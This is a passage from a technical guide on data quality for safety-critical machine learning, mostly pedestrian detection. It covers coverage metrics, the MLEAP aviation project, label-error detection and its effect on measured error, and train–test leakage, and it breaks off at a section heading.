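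These methods find gaps in the data, but they do not measure how often the car would encounter the missing conditions. Good–Turing estimation is one way to do so. If f₁ combinations appear exactly once in a random sample of n scenes, the probability that the next scene shows a combination absent from the sample is about f₁/n. For example, if engineers sort 10,000 independent scenes into the 4,096 combinations and find 300 that appear once, they should expect about 3% of future scenes to show a combination missing from the data.

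*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends this idea from unseen states to states with fewer than a chosen number of samples. B is the share of operation that falls in such states. Overall accuracy is (1 − B) times the accuracy in well-covered states, plus B times the accuracy in thinly covered ones. If B is 10% and the two accuracies are 98% and 70%, overall accuracy is 95.2%, which hides the much lower accuracy in the thinly covered states. A second version of the measure weights each state by the harm an error there could cause.

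In Pal and colleagues' experiments, measured coverage depended heavily on how a state was defined. They divided 1,533 short recordings of two people wearing motion sensors into 14 states by activity alone. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five samples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and took this as evidence that the method is general.

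That conclusion is doubtful, because 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave most codes with fewer than five patients whatever the application. The sensor recordings also overlap by half, so they are not independent samples. Good–Turing estimation was invented to account for unseen states, but Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give those states no weight. The measure is more useful for comparing two datasets under one fixed list of states than for grading one dataset on its own.

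Engineers can't use f₁/n on a dataset they have deliberately filled with rare cases, because that dataset is not a random sample of driving. They need a separate random sample from operation to make the estimate.

### Distances in a learned feature space

Counting works only if someone has recorded the conditions for each image. Without those records, engineers can pass the images through a neural network that turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its coordinates. Images that the network treats as similar are close together, and unusual ones are far from the rest.

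A common rarity score is the average distance from a sample to its nearest neighbours. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) calculates it for text within each topic, because an ordinary example of a rare topic would otherwise look unusual. If a pedestrian dataset has few night images, it makes sense to compare them only with each other, to keep ordinary ones from scoring as rare.

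Engineers can also use distances to select samples. In farthest-first traversal, they start with one sample and repeatedly add the one farthest from all those already chosen. *LeCuration* (2026) applies this method to recorded episodes in a 196-dimensional space. The chosen episodes are more spread out than a random sample, as the method guarantees, but nobody has yet trained a model on them to see whether it performs better.

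*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) provides some evidence that coverage of this kind matters. In its experiments, picking the samples with the highest individual scores gave low coverage and low accuracy, while picking for balance or coverage made both high. The advantage of these two methods over random selection was nearly the same for a simple linear model and a small neural network, which suggests that it came from the data. However, the experiments measured ordinary accuracy, which can rise without any improvement on the rare cases that matter for safety.

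The main weakness is that the network may discard the relevant differences. Training it to separate pedestrians from background does not teach it to separate wheelchair users from people walking, so a dataset without wheelchair users could look well covered. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that coverage was better at anticipating errors when measured in a space produced by metric learning, which trains a network to place different classes farther apart but does not separate groups within a class.

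### What the MLEAP project tested

EASA commissioned the largest practical comparison of these methods in the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024. The partners were the French testing laboratory LNE, the safety consultancy Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) distinguishes completeness from representativeness, which requires key characteristics to have similar distributions in the data and in the real inputs.

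The team found more than 80 candidate methods and chose about 20 to test. It tried them first on practice datasets, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and selecting collision-avoidance manoeuvres for drones.

| Method | What it does | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Projects the data onto a plot that may show clusters and gaps | Exposed sparse lightning-strike images; inconclusive for collision avoidance |
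| Uncovered-pattern search | Finds combinations with too few samples | Found few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents; needs good metadata |
| Entropy | Measures the variety of pixel values or labels | A useful but coarse first check |
| Sample similarity | Compares datasets through embeddings | Slow and unstable on speech |
| Cleanlab, a data-checking tool | Flags outliers, near-duplicates and suspect labels | Flagged 3,445 issues in 60,000 digit images; its three suspect labels in the aircraft data were all false alarms |
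| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of a network respond to the data | Flexible, but needs access to the inside of the model |
| Feature-space metrics | Measure how a trained network arranges the classes | Inconclusive on damage detection |
| Risk-based review | Experts compare the data with the intended population | Applies to any data, but needs expertise and reference figures |

The lightning-strike images show how an assessor who relies on one method can overestimate coverage. The training set had only 28 of them, and the team made 20 altered copies of each. The copies filled much of the empty space on the plot, which the MLEAP Consortium took as a sign of better completeness. But the typical variety within an image, measured by entropy, hardly changed. Neuron coverage followed the same trends with and without the copies, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that the model was not learning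 from them.

None of the embeddings tested on speech reliably captured meaning. The team first compared two identical sets of three spoken commands, which should have scored 1.0, but got 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 on successive runs because the network produced different embeddings for the same recording. The team then tried three other networks on pairs of commands with the same meaning in different words, such as "increase the sound" and "volume up". Average similarity ranged from 52% to 86%, depending on the network. Comparing three commands with three others took about ten minutes on a laptop.

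The risk-based review rated the air traffic recordings as unrepresentative because women made up 25% of them, compared with a reference figure of 4.9% for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians combined. Women accounted for 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference of about 5%, but nearly half of the controllers' recordings, compared with a reference of 20%.

Removing women's recordings would have improved the rating but given the model fewer female voices to learn from. Completeness can conflict with representativeness this way whenever a group is rare, because developers have to overrepresent the group for the model to learn it. They can do this in the training set and still weight the test results by how often each group occurs in use.

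The MLEAP Consortium judged data quality management to be at "a low degree of maturity". No tool measured completeness or representativeness directly, and every result needed expert interpretation. The consortium advised combining several methods, before and after training, and documenting the reasons for choosing them. EASA can ask applicants for such a justification now, but it has no score for which it could set a pass mark.

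### Small groups and uneven features

Some gaps in the data lie within a single class. Wheelchair users, people bending to tie a shoe and children in carnival costume are all pedestrians, but each group looks unlike most other pedestrians. Researchers call such a group a small disjunct if it forms a small, isolated region of the input space that contains only one class.

Average results can hide a detector's failure to recognize children or a rare group such as wheelchair users. If a detector misses all 50 wheelchair users among 10,000 pedestrians and 3% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is only 3.5%.

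When nobody has labelled the groups, engineers can search for them by measuring nearest-neighbour distances within the pedestrian class and inspecting the most isolated images. They can also map regions where all the samples belong to one class, or ask people who know the setting, such as road-safety officers and disability organisations. Ashmore and colleagues listed this search as an open problem, DM07. It remains open because isolated images cannot reveal a group that is absent from the data.

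Feature imbalance is easier to detect. If nearly all the pedestrians are between 20 and 40 years old, a count by age will show it. Its effect on performance is much harder to predict. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets in which some combinations of features were much more common than others. As the data became more skewed, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard feature-importance rankings did not predict which skews would matter, and adding more data did not always help. This was a pilot study, but it is evidence against requiring every feature to be equally common.

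The most direct remedy is targeted collection. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes planning it as a series of decisions, in which each new route should meet as many unmet data requirements as possible in the fewest kilometres. Unlike the other remedies, targeted collection adds new people and new scenes to the data. It fails for events that are too rare or too dangerous to film, so teams use generated images for those. The pilot study suggests that it can also fail when missing images were not the cause of the errors.

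Resampling changes how often the model sees the images a team already has. Oversampling repeats rare cases, and undersampling removes common ones. If a training set has ten children and 990 adults, showing each child 99 times makes the totals equal, but the model has still seen only ten children and may memorise details such as their coats. Undersampling to ten adults would also make the totals equal, but it would discard 98% of the data.

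Balancing the classes also does little to improve coverage of the groups within them. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measured how well image datasets of birds, faces and skin conditions covered different attributes within each class. Some classes were much better covered than others, and chance and the overall frequency of the attributes could not fully explain the gap. Resampling to equalise the classes left their ranking by coverage almost unchanged. For the detector, using equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians would leave wheelchair users just as rare among the pedestrians.

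Reweighting makes errors on rare cases count for more during training, without changing the images. Ashmore and colleagues warn that this can be ineffective for deep networks trained for a long time. A large network can eventually fit every training image, and once its errors are all close to zero, multiplying some of them by 99 changes very little. Teams that use reweighting should therefore measure the miss rate for the rare group on people outside the training set and compare it with the rate from a model trained without reweighting.

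### What operating data reveal

Once cars are on the road, their recordings can expose gaps in the data that the developers missed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a "data flywheel" in which software flags the model's likely errors during use, annotators relabel those images, and engineers retrain the model and release it again. By early 2026, Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, and Waymo was using a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving.

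A data flywheel can correct only the errors that something flags. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no detection to review. The car needs a second source of evidence, such as the radar picking up an object and the driver then braking hard while the camera system reported nothing. Engineers should also save a small random sample of ordinary driving, because flagged events alone cannot show how common each condition is.

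That random sample lets them check whether the dataset's coverage has gone out of date. Each month, they can use the 2021 measure of difference to count the combinations that appear on the road but not in the training set. If the share of such combinations rises from 1% to 4% after a city permits electric scooters on its pavements, the unchanged dataset now covers less of what the car encounters.

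The measure will not change if the same combinations occur at different frequencies, for example when a manufacturer starts selling the car in a snowier country. Statistical tests that compare the two distributions can detect this shift. However, Pal and colleagues point out that such a test may correctly find no shift while the model still fails in states that had little data from the start. Engineers therefore need to search for gaps in coverage as well as compare the distributions over time.

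Aviation projects are starting to plan for this upkeep. *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) includes long-term maintenance, version control and bias monitoring in the dataset lifecycle. It is based on the JARVIS project's work on three digital assistants for pilots, controllers and airports.

### Conditions that nobody named

Coverage scores count only the conditions someone thought to name, which is the most serious objection to them. The six-condition dataset could have all 240 pairs even if every pedestrian in it wore ordinary clothes. If an engineer added clothing as a seventh condition, with four values, the number of pairs would rise to 336. The data would contain 264 of them, so pair coverage would drop from 100% to 79% with the same images. SMIRK's trouble with its construction worker came from this kind of gap.

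Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that coverage counts too many combinations, including many that never occur naturally and some that would arise only in an attack. Cody and colleagues answered earlier criticism and still recommend coverage for machine learning. Comparing two real datasets avoids much of this problem because it counts only combinations that have occurred somewhere. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* similarly cautions that some attributes may be missing from a species in its bird images because no such bird exists.

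Neither reply helps with a condition that is missing from the list. Embeddings can reveal unnamed differences if the network preserves them, and operating data can reveal others after the car has encountered them. To estimate how many conditions are missing before release, a manufacturer can have two groups write lists independently. If one group names 40 conditions, the other names 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives an estimated total of 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The two lists together contain 47 conditions, so about three are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both groups learned from the same guidance.

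### Predicting failures before deployment

A coverage score is useful if it predicts where the model will fail. The evidence on this so far comes mostly from benchmark datasets, where researchers can measure accuracy immediately. To test a score on real systems, developers would calculate it for every pair of operating conditions before release and file the results with an outside body. After a year, independent reviewers would estimate the failure rate for each pair from a random sample of encounters. They would need failure rates rather than counts because conditions that occur more often tend to produce more failures.

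A reasonable target for this test, which involves no adversary, is for the lowest-scoring tenth of pairs to have at least five times the failure rate of the rest, on at least eight of ten systems whose developers did not help design the score. The score should also do better than simply counting the images for each pair, since otherwise the extra work is wasted.

Testing whether a low coverage score predicts failures is hard because developers who see a low score will usually collect more data, and the predicted failures may then never happen. The organisers of such a test would have to leave some gaps in the data unfilled, which is acceptable only where the model's output cannot cause harm, for example in cars where the detector runs in the background and has no connection to the brakes.

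## Finding and correcting label errors

Coverage counts depend on labels. If annotators overlook half the wheelchair users in a dataset, the count is too low and the detector learns to treat those people as background.

Professionally labelled data can still contain errors. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, examined two driving datasets labelled by leading commercial vendors. They found errors in 32 of the 46 scenes in the validation set of the public Lyft Level 5 dataset. They also exhaustively audited a 15-second scene from their own organisation's data and found 24 objects that the vendor had not labelled.

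### Wrong, missing, imprecise and ambiguous labels

An annotator labelling images for object detection may give an object the wrong class, overlook it, or draw its box in the wrong place. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) measured all three kinds of error by re-annotating the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes and the general datasets COCO and Pascal VOC. Some annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then classified each object. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall, and their class has a probability of at least 80% based on the annotators' answers.

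| Dataset | Missing (all / clear) | Misplaced box (all / clear) | Wrong class (all / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

Most of the missing objects are small or hard to see. Among clear objects, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in three of the four datasets. The 57.4% for KITTI also includes objects that its annotators deliberately left unlabeled in areas they marked "don't care".

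An earlier audit of KITTI's pedestrian labels excluded those areas. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Counting only people at least 25 pixels tall, they found 228 unlabelled pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes. Under the stricter definition of a clear object, 42 pedestrians were still unlabelled. That is more than 4% of the original label count, so these data would fail a requirement that annotators overlook at most 1% of pedestrians.

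Some disagreements, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian, have no right answer until someone writes a rule. In the 2025 audit, annotators answered two simpler questions instead: whether the object was a real human, and what the person was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who said the person was walking gives a soft label, which is a probability instead of a yes or no. If all 11 annotators see a human and six say the person is walking, the soft label is 0.55. Asking two questions took 57 seconds per box instead of 38, but narrowed the average confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.29.

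The rule for labeling someone who could be either a pedestrian or a cyclist should depend on the hazard. Confusing the two does little harm if the car brakes for both and the bounding box is right. But if the car brakes only for pedestrians, as SMIRK does, the team has to choose one label for these cases and use it every time.

### Why annotators can agree and be wrong

Annotation rules also cover less obvious details, such as how much of a person must be visible and what a box should enclose. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) compared vehicle dimensions estimated by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, with the labels in the Waymo Open Dataset. The widths and heights differed considerably, possibly because the model gave factory dimensions while the labels included mirrors and antennas. Either convention is usable, but mixing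 them makes a dataset's labels inconsistent.

To check whether people apply the rules consistently, teams use double labelling, in which two annotators label the same samples independently and a third resolves the differences. Raw agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 image crops as pedestrians, but only 20 of these are the same crops. They agree on 940 crops, or 94%. Two people who each marked 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

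κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A high kappa shows that labels are consistent, but they can still be inaccurate. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that extract labels from radiologists' written reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. On a sample of 2,160 studies, the programs gave identical results for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Radiologists who examined the images found 1,080 cases, of which both programs had found only 14. In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report didn't mention the heart's size, probably because the doctor was writing about a more urgent problem. The radiologists who examined the images could also read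 the reports, so the audit was not blind.

Annotators who follow the same procedure can also make the same error. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car on a motorway moves 3 metres. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* that annotators had fitted boxes to the laser points without allowing for this delay. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. A second annotator fitting a box to the same points would have misplaced it in the same way. The study excluded objects slower than 3 metres per second, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a scan.

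Labelling software can also produce agreement by suggesting a class. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class, the average probability of that class rose by 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and 7 points for Pascal VOC, but did not rise for KITTI. Teams that want independent opinions should hide the suggestion, at least on a sample.

### Confident learning

Nobody can double-check millions of labels by hand, so teams use models to choose which ones to review. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, flags labels that a model's predicted probabilities contradict.

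The team divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains a model on four, and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every sample a prediction from a model that never trained on its label. The team then calculates a threshold for each class, which is the average predicted probability of that class among samples labelled with it. If the threshold for "cyclist" is 0.70, an image labelled "pedestrian" with a predicted probability of 0.80 for "cyclist" goes to a reviewer. Using a separate threshold for each class avoids penalising classes to which the model generally assigns lower probabilities.

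The method works well on errors that researchers have inserted deliberately. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared it with an audit that takes less compute and needs only the final model. The two separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well across 11 settings, but confident learning did worse in every run with asymmetric noise, where one class is mistaken for another but not the reverse. Human annotators often make errors of this kind, for example by labelling people who push bicycles as cyclists.

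A flag can also mean that the model is wrong, as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a general image collection that people have relabelled twice. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. If a team deleted every image that all 66 got wrong, nearly 40% of the deleted images would have correct labels. In a pedestrian dataset, those might show the half-hidden people at night that the detector most needs to learn.

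Confident learning in its basic form can only flag existing labels, so it cannot find an object that nobody labelled. To find these objects, teams run a detector and review the boxes that match no label. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods on the real errors from their 2026 audit, and all three did worse than ranking the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, this ranking found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. In the 2025 pedestrian audit, existing methods missed up to 66% of the overlooked or misplaced people, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box for them.

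### Checks across time and sensors

Driving data contain a second source of evidence, because objects persist between frames and several sensors see them at once. Kang, Guibas and colleagues, in *Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*, describe checks that need only a few lines of code:

- If overlapping boxes appear in frames 1 and 3, there should be a box in frame 2.
- A tracked object should not change from a car to a truck.
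- A car's box should not be more than 10 metres above the ground.
- A three-dimensional box from the lidar, projected onto the camera image, should match the box that a separate detector draws there.

Writing a rule for every fault is impractical, so Kang and colleagues built Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels which volumes and speeds are normal for each type of object. To find overlooked objects, Fixy links a detector's boxes over time into tracks, discards any track that a person has labelled, and ranks the rest by plausibility. If an unlabelled track is steady and has a normal size and speed, it is probably a real object.

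In the one exhaustively audited scene, Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class included 18 of the 24 missing objects (75%), so reviewing only those suggestions would leave six objects unlabeled. On the Lyft data, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for hand-written checks ranked by model confidence. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second near the recording car, that both the vendor and an internal audit had missed.

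### Labels and audits by foundation models

Teams increasingly use foundation models, large general-purpose models, to write labels, and these labels can be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited 1,047 test questions on medical calculations by having labelling agents recompute the answers. For 887 questions, a large majority of the agents' attempts agreed on a result. Of these results, 220 differed from the original answer by more than 5%, and another 66 indicated that the question had no valid answer. At least 27.3% of the test labels were therefore probably wrong. The true share could be higher, because the 160 questions without a clear majority were the hard ones.

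*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a much better result for 7,285 questions and answers about driving scenes. An annotator who had not previously reviewed the scene answered each of 365 randomly sampled questions without seeing the published answer. Three of the annotators' answers (0.8%) differed from the published ones.

Foundation models can also check labels, though they are better at judging classes than positions. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar et al., 2025) inserted errors into KITTI and asked vision-language models to find them. Among the suspicious labels it reviewed, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. A smaller model, Llama, caught 90% of the misplaced boxes after training on examples of such errors. The system also found 39 errors that were already in KITTI.

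Newer models still miss many wrong labels, so their approval is weak evidence that labels are correct. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On random ImageNet images, the judges found 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of images that an older classifier got wrong, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140 images, and the judges found one of those 14.

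### What label errors do to a safety claim

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a crop contains a pedestrian. Let e be its true error rate and q the share of wrong test labels. The test records an error in two situations: when the model is wrong and the label is right, and when the model is right and the label is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, these have probabilities e(1 − q) and q(1 − e), so

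measured error = e(1 − q) + q(1 − e) = e + q − 2eq.

If a model's true error is 0.1% and 1% of the test labels are wrong, its measured error is about 1.1% (0.1% + 1% − 0.002%). A model with twice the true error would have a measured error of about 1.2%, so the test barely distinguishes the two. A larger test set does not help if it has the same share of wrong labels.

In principle, a developer could correct for this by calculating the true error as e = (measured error − q) / (1 − 2q), but q has to be known very accurately. If the measured error is 1.1% and q is 0.8%, the formula gives a true error of 0.3%. If q is 1.2%, it gives a negative number.

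The formula also assumes independence, which is unlikely when people and models find the same images difficult. Consider 10,000 crops, of which the model gets 150 wrong and the annotators get 100 wrong, with 60 of these errors on the same crops:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,810 | 40 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 60 |

On the 60 shared errors, the model agrees with the wrong label, so the test scores it as correct. The test therefore records 90 + 40 = 130 errors, or 1.3%, which is below the true rate of 1.5%. If the label errors had been independent of the model's errors, the measured rate would have been about 2.5%. Whatever the overlap, the true error rate cannot exceed the measured rate plus the label error rate q, which gives 2.3% here. A developer who knows nothing about the overlap should claim only that bound, which cannot fall below 1% when 1% of the labels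 are wrong.

KITTI may show this effect on a large scale. Penquitt and colleagues tested RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, and found an average precision of 78.5 out of 100 on those labels but 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, outscoring RT-DETR-L on the new labels. The trained detector had probably learned to ignore what the annotators ignored. Part of the drop reflects KITTI's "don't care" convention, but a detector that learned to ignore distant people because of this convention would still miss them when used in a car.

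The same problem arises when one foundation model labels both the training and the test data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) had a model from a different family relabel 1,065 test items labelled this way. The new labels differed from the originals on 37 items, which tended to be ones where the trained model also made errors.

### Relabelling everything or only the disagreements

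The quickest way to clean a test set is to review only the samples on which the model and the label disagree, but this biases the measured error rate in the model's favour. In the example above, reviewers would examine the 130 disagreements, find the 40 bad labels, and leave the model with 90 errors. The measured rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.9%, further from the true 1.5%, because reviewers would not see the 60 errors that the model and the labels share.

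Guo's results show how much one-sided correction can affect scores. On the ImageNet images in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, adding the correct answers while still accepting the old ones raised the best model's score by 8.0 points. Accepting only classes that annotators had found in the image raised it by 1.0 point. The model gained from the corrected labels but lost credit for 13% of the answers previously counted as correct, because those answers had matched wrong labels.

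A compromise is to review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,870 agreements and find six shared errors, the estimated total among the agreements is about 59, which brings the model's estimated error rate back to 1.5%. The sampling uncertainty is wide, with a range of about 1.1% to 2.2%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar design for auditing labels from language models, with more of the checks directed to where missed cases are likely. For pedestrians, those would be night scenes and crowded pavements.

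For a safety test set, relabelling everything is usually worth the effort. The most thorough procedure in the 2025 pedestrian audit took about 230 seconds of annotators' time per box. At that rate, the 1,584 test pedestrians derived earlier from the 7% limit on misses would take about 100 hours. Less thorough relabelling can do harm, since asking 11 people only "Is this a pedestrian?" introduced more errors than it removed. Training sets are too large to relabel in full, but reviewing only the suspicious labels makes sense there because the purpose is to improve the model, not to measure it.

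### A bound for each class

Progress would mean that developers state an upper limit on the remaining label error rate for each class that matters to a hazard, such as children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, and that a blind expert audit of a random sample confirms it. For the detector's test set, a reasonable limit is 1% at 95% confidence. An audit would meet this limit if it found no errors among 299 randomly chosen people in a class. The *CausalDriveBench* audit would not meet it, because its three errors in 365 rule out only error rates above about 2.1%, and that figure covers all question types together. This criterion assumes that errors are honest mistakes, because someone who deliberately flips labels can target the few that matter.

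A sample of existing boxes cannot include anyone the annotators overlooked, so the auditors must search whole images, without seeing the existing labels or the model's output. Finding 299 wheelchair users this way could mean searching hundreds of thousands of street images. Staged recordings with known participants would be a cheaper way to measure how often annotators overlook wheelchair users, but they would probably underestimate the rate.

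Auditors also make mistakes. Guo's annotator missed four of 14 known label errors, so organisers should mix known errors into the sample and adjust the estimated error rate for the share that auditors miss. They should also decide beforehand how to count unclear cases. The same annotator marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear, and the share of wrong labels is 7% if those images count as correct but 37% if they count as wrong.

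## Building a test set that can support a safety claim

Even with perfect labels, a test set can support a safety claim only if its samples are independent of each other and of the data used in development.

### Shared scenes, patients and streets

A random split puts near-identical frames from the same recording in both the training and validation sets. A model can then score well by memorising backgrounds, and *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) gives the example of VisDrone, a collection of drone videos of city streets.

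This kind of leakage can make a useless model look accurate. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, researchers trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from slices of brain scans. Splitting the slices at random, instead of keeping each person's slices together, raised accuracy by 40–55% on smaller datasets and 25–45% on larger ones. The researchers then assigned the diagnoses at random, which left nothing to learn. The networks still scored 95% with the random split, presumably because they recognised individual brains. On people they had not seen, they scored 50%, the same as guessing.

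The remedy is to split the data by source. The SMIRK team, for example, split theirs by human figure and video sequence. This takes almost no extra work, but many researchers don't do it. *MalariaNet* describes a standard malaria dataset with 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split it by cell, even though every filename identifies the slide. A review of dental X-ray studies, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting by patient.

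Driving data also need to be split by location, because separate recordings often cover the same street. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains that the makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, split their recordings by time. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) reports that about 80% of nuScenes validation samples and 45% of those in Argoverse 2 lie within five metres of a training sample.

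In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how sharing streets between training and test data affects scores on NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path from sensor data. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which training and test scenes came from separate neighbourhoods, trained each model once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For two of the three models with sensors, the share of scenes scoring zero roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% and from 2.7% to 5.5%.

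The location of the losses is good evidence of memorisation. One model lost 6.9 points at places that the original training drives had passed, and 0.7 points elsewhere. In earlier research, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one of these models on a benchmark that partly re-renders its scenes. But when Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is still unclear whether memorisation also inflates scores on re-rendered scenes. Either way, a manufacturer that plans to sell a pedestrian detector in new towns should test it in towns absent from the training set.

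### Duplicate searches and deliberate leaks

Splitting by source fails if the records are wrong or if the same image arrives from two suppliers, so engineers also search for duplicates. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of images of data-centre hardware, uses a perceptual hash, which summarises an image's appearance in 64 bits. It groups images whose hashes differ from that of a central image by at most six bits, and puts each group entirely into one set. A random split would have left 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training, while the group split leaves none. However, a hash will not match two photographs of the same person taken from opposite sides of the road, so engineers need to split by source as well as search for duplicates.

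Another way to check a split for leakage is to leak some test data into the training set on purpose. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that adding 10–20% leakage to a clean split raises a detector's scores sharply. If the scores hardly move, the split was probably leaking already. The original split of Cirrus, the automotive dataset used in the study, had no duplicates, but each deliberate leak raised the main scores by no more than 2%, so the researchers concluded that the split already had a leak. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and scores may also stay flat because the model has little room to improve.

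### Clues, tuning and pretraining

A model can also learn from a feature that it will not have in use. Suppose each training image comes with the car's speed half a second later. A sudden drop reveals that the driver braked for someone, but the detector cannot know that later speed when it must decide. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage, shows that correct splitting does not prevent this. In its example, adding a feature calculated from each person's diagnoses inflates the results even though no person appears on both sides of the split.

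Engineers list every input, record when its value becomes available, and remove any input that arrives after the model must make its prediction. Misleading clues inside an image are harder to list. The National Academies describe a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, and suggest altering backgrounds to see whether the system's answers change.

Each time developers compare models by their test scores and keep the best one, they leak information from the test set and select partly for luck. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 tabular datasets using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points inflated it by 0.045. Using the whole dataset to calculate how to scale the inputs,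 a mistake that textbooks emphasise, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. The inflation from choosing the best starting point disappeared at 5,000 samples. Roth leaves open whether these figures apply to images.

Random splits can also hide changes over time. In 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, hiding these changes inflated AUC by another 0.023 on average. Engineers can check for the effect by training on older recordings and testing on newer ones.

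A sealed test guards against repeated tuning. Someone outside the development team holds the data, runs the finished model once and records the result. The National Academies recommend that a separate team also specify and collect these data. If the model fails and the developers see which images it got wrong, they need a new test set for the next attempt.

Many detectors start from a network that another organisation has trained on a huge image collection, which may include the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap between training and test images in every dataset it examined, and also looked for test images in the collections used to train large models. Leaked images usually raised scores, but sometimes lowered them when the two datasets labelled the same image differently. If the owner discloses the pretraining collection, developers can use hashes to search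 it for test images. Otherwise, they can be sure an image is absent only if it was recorded after the network's training ended.

### The zero-failure bound

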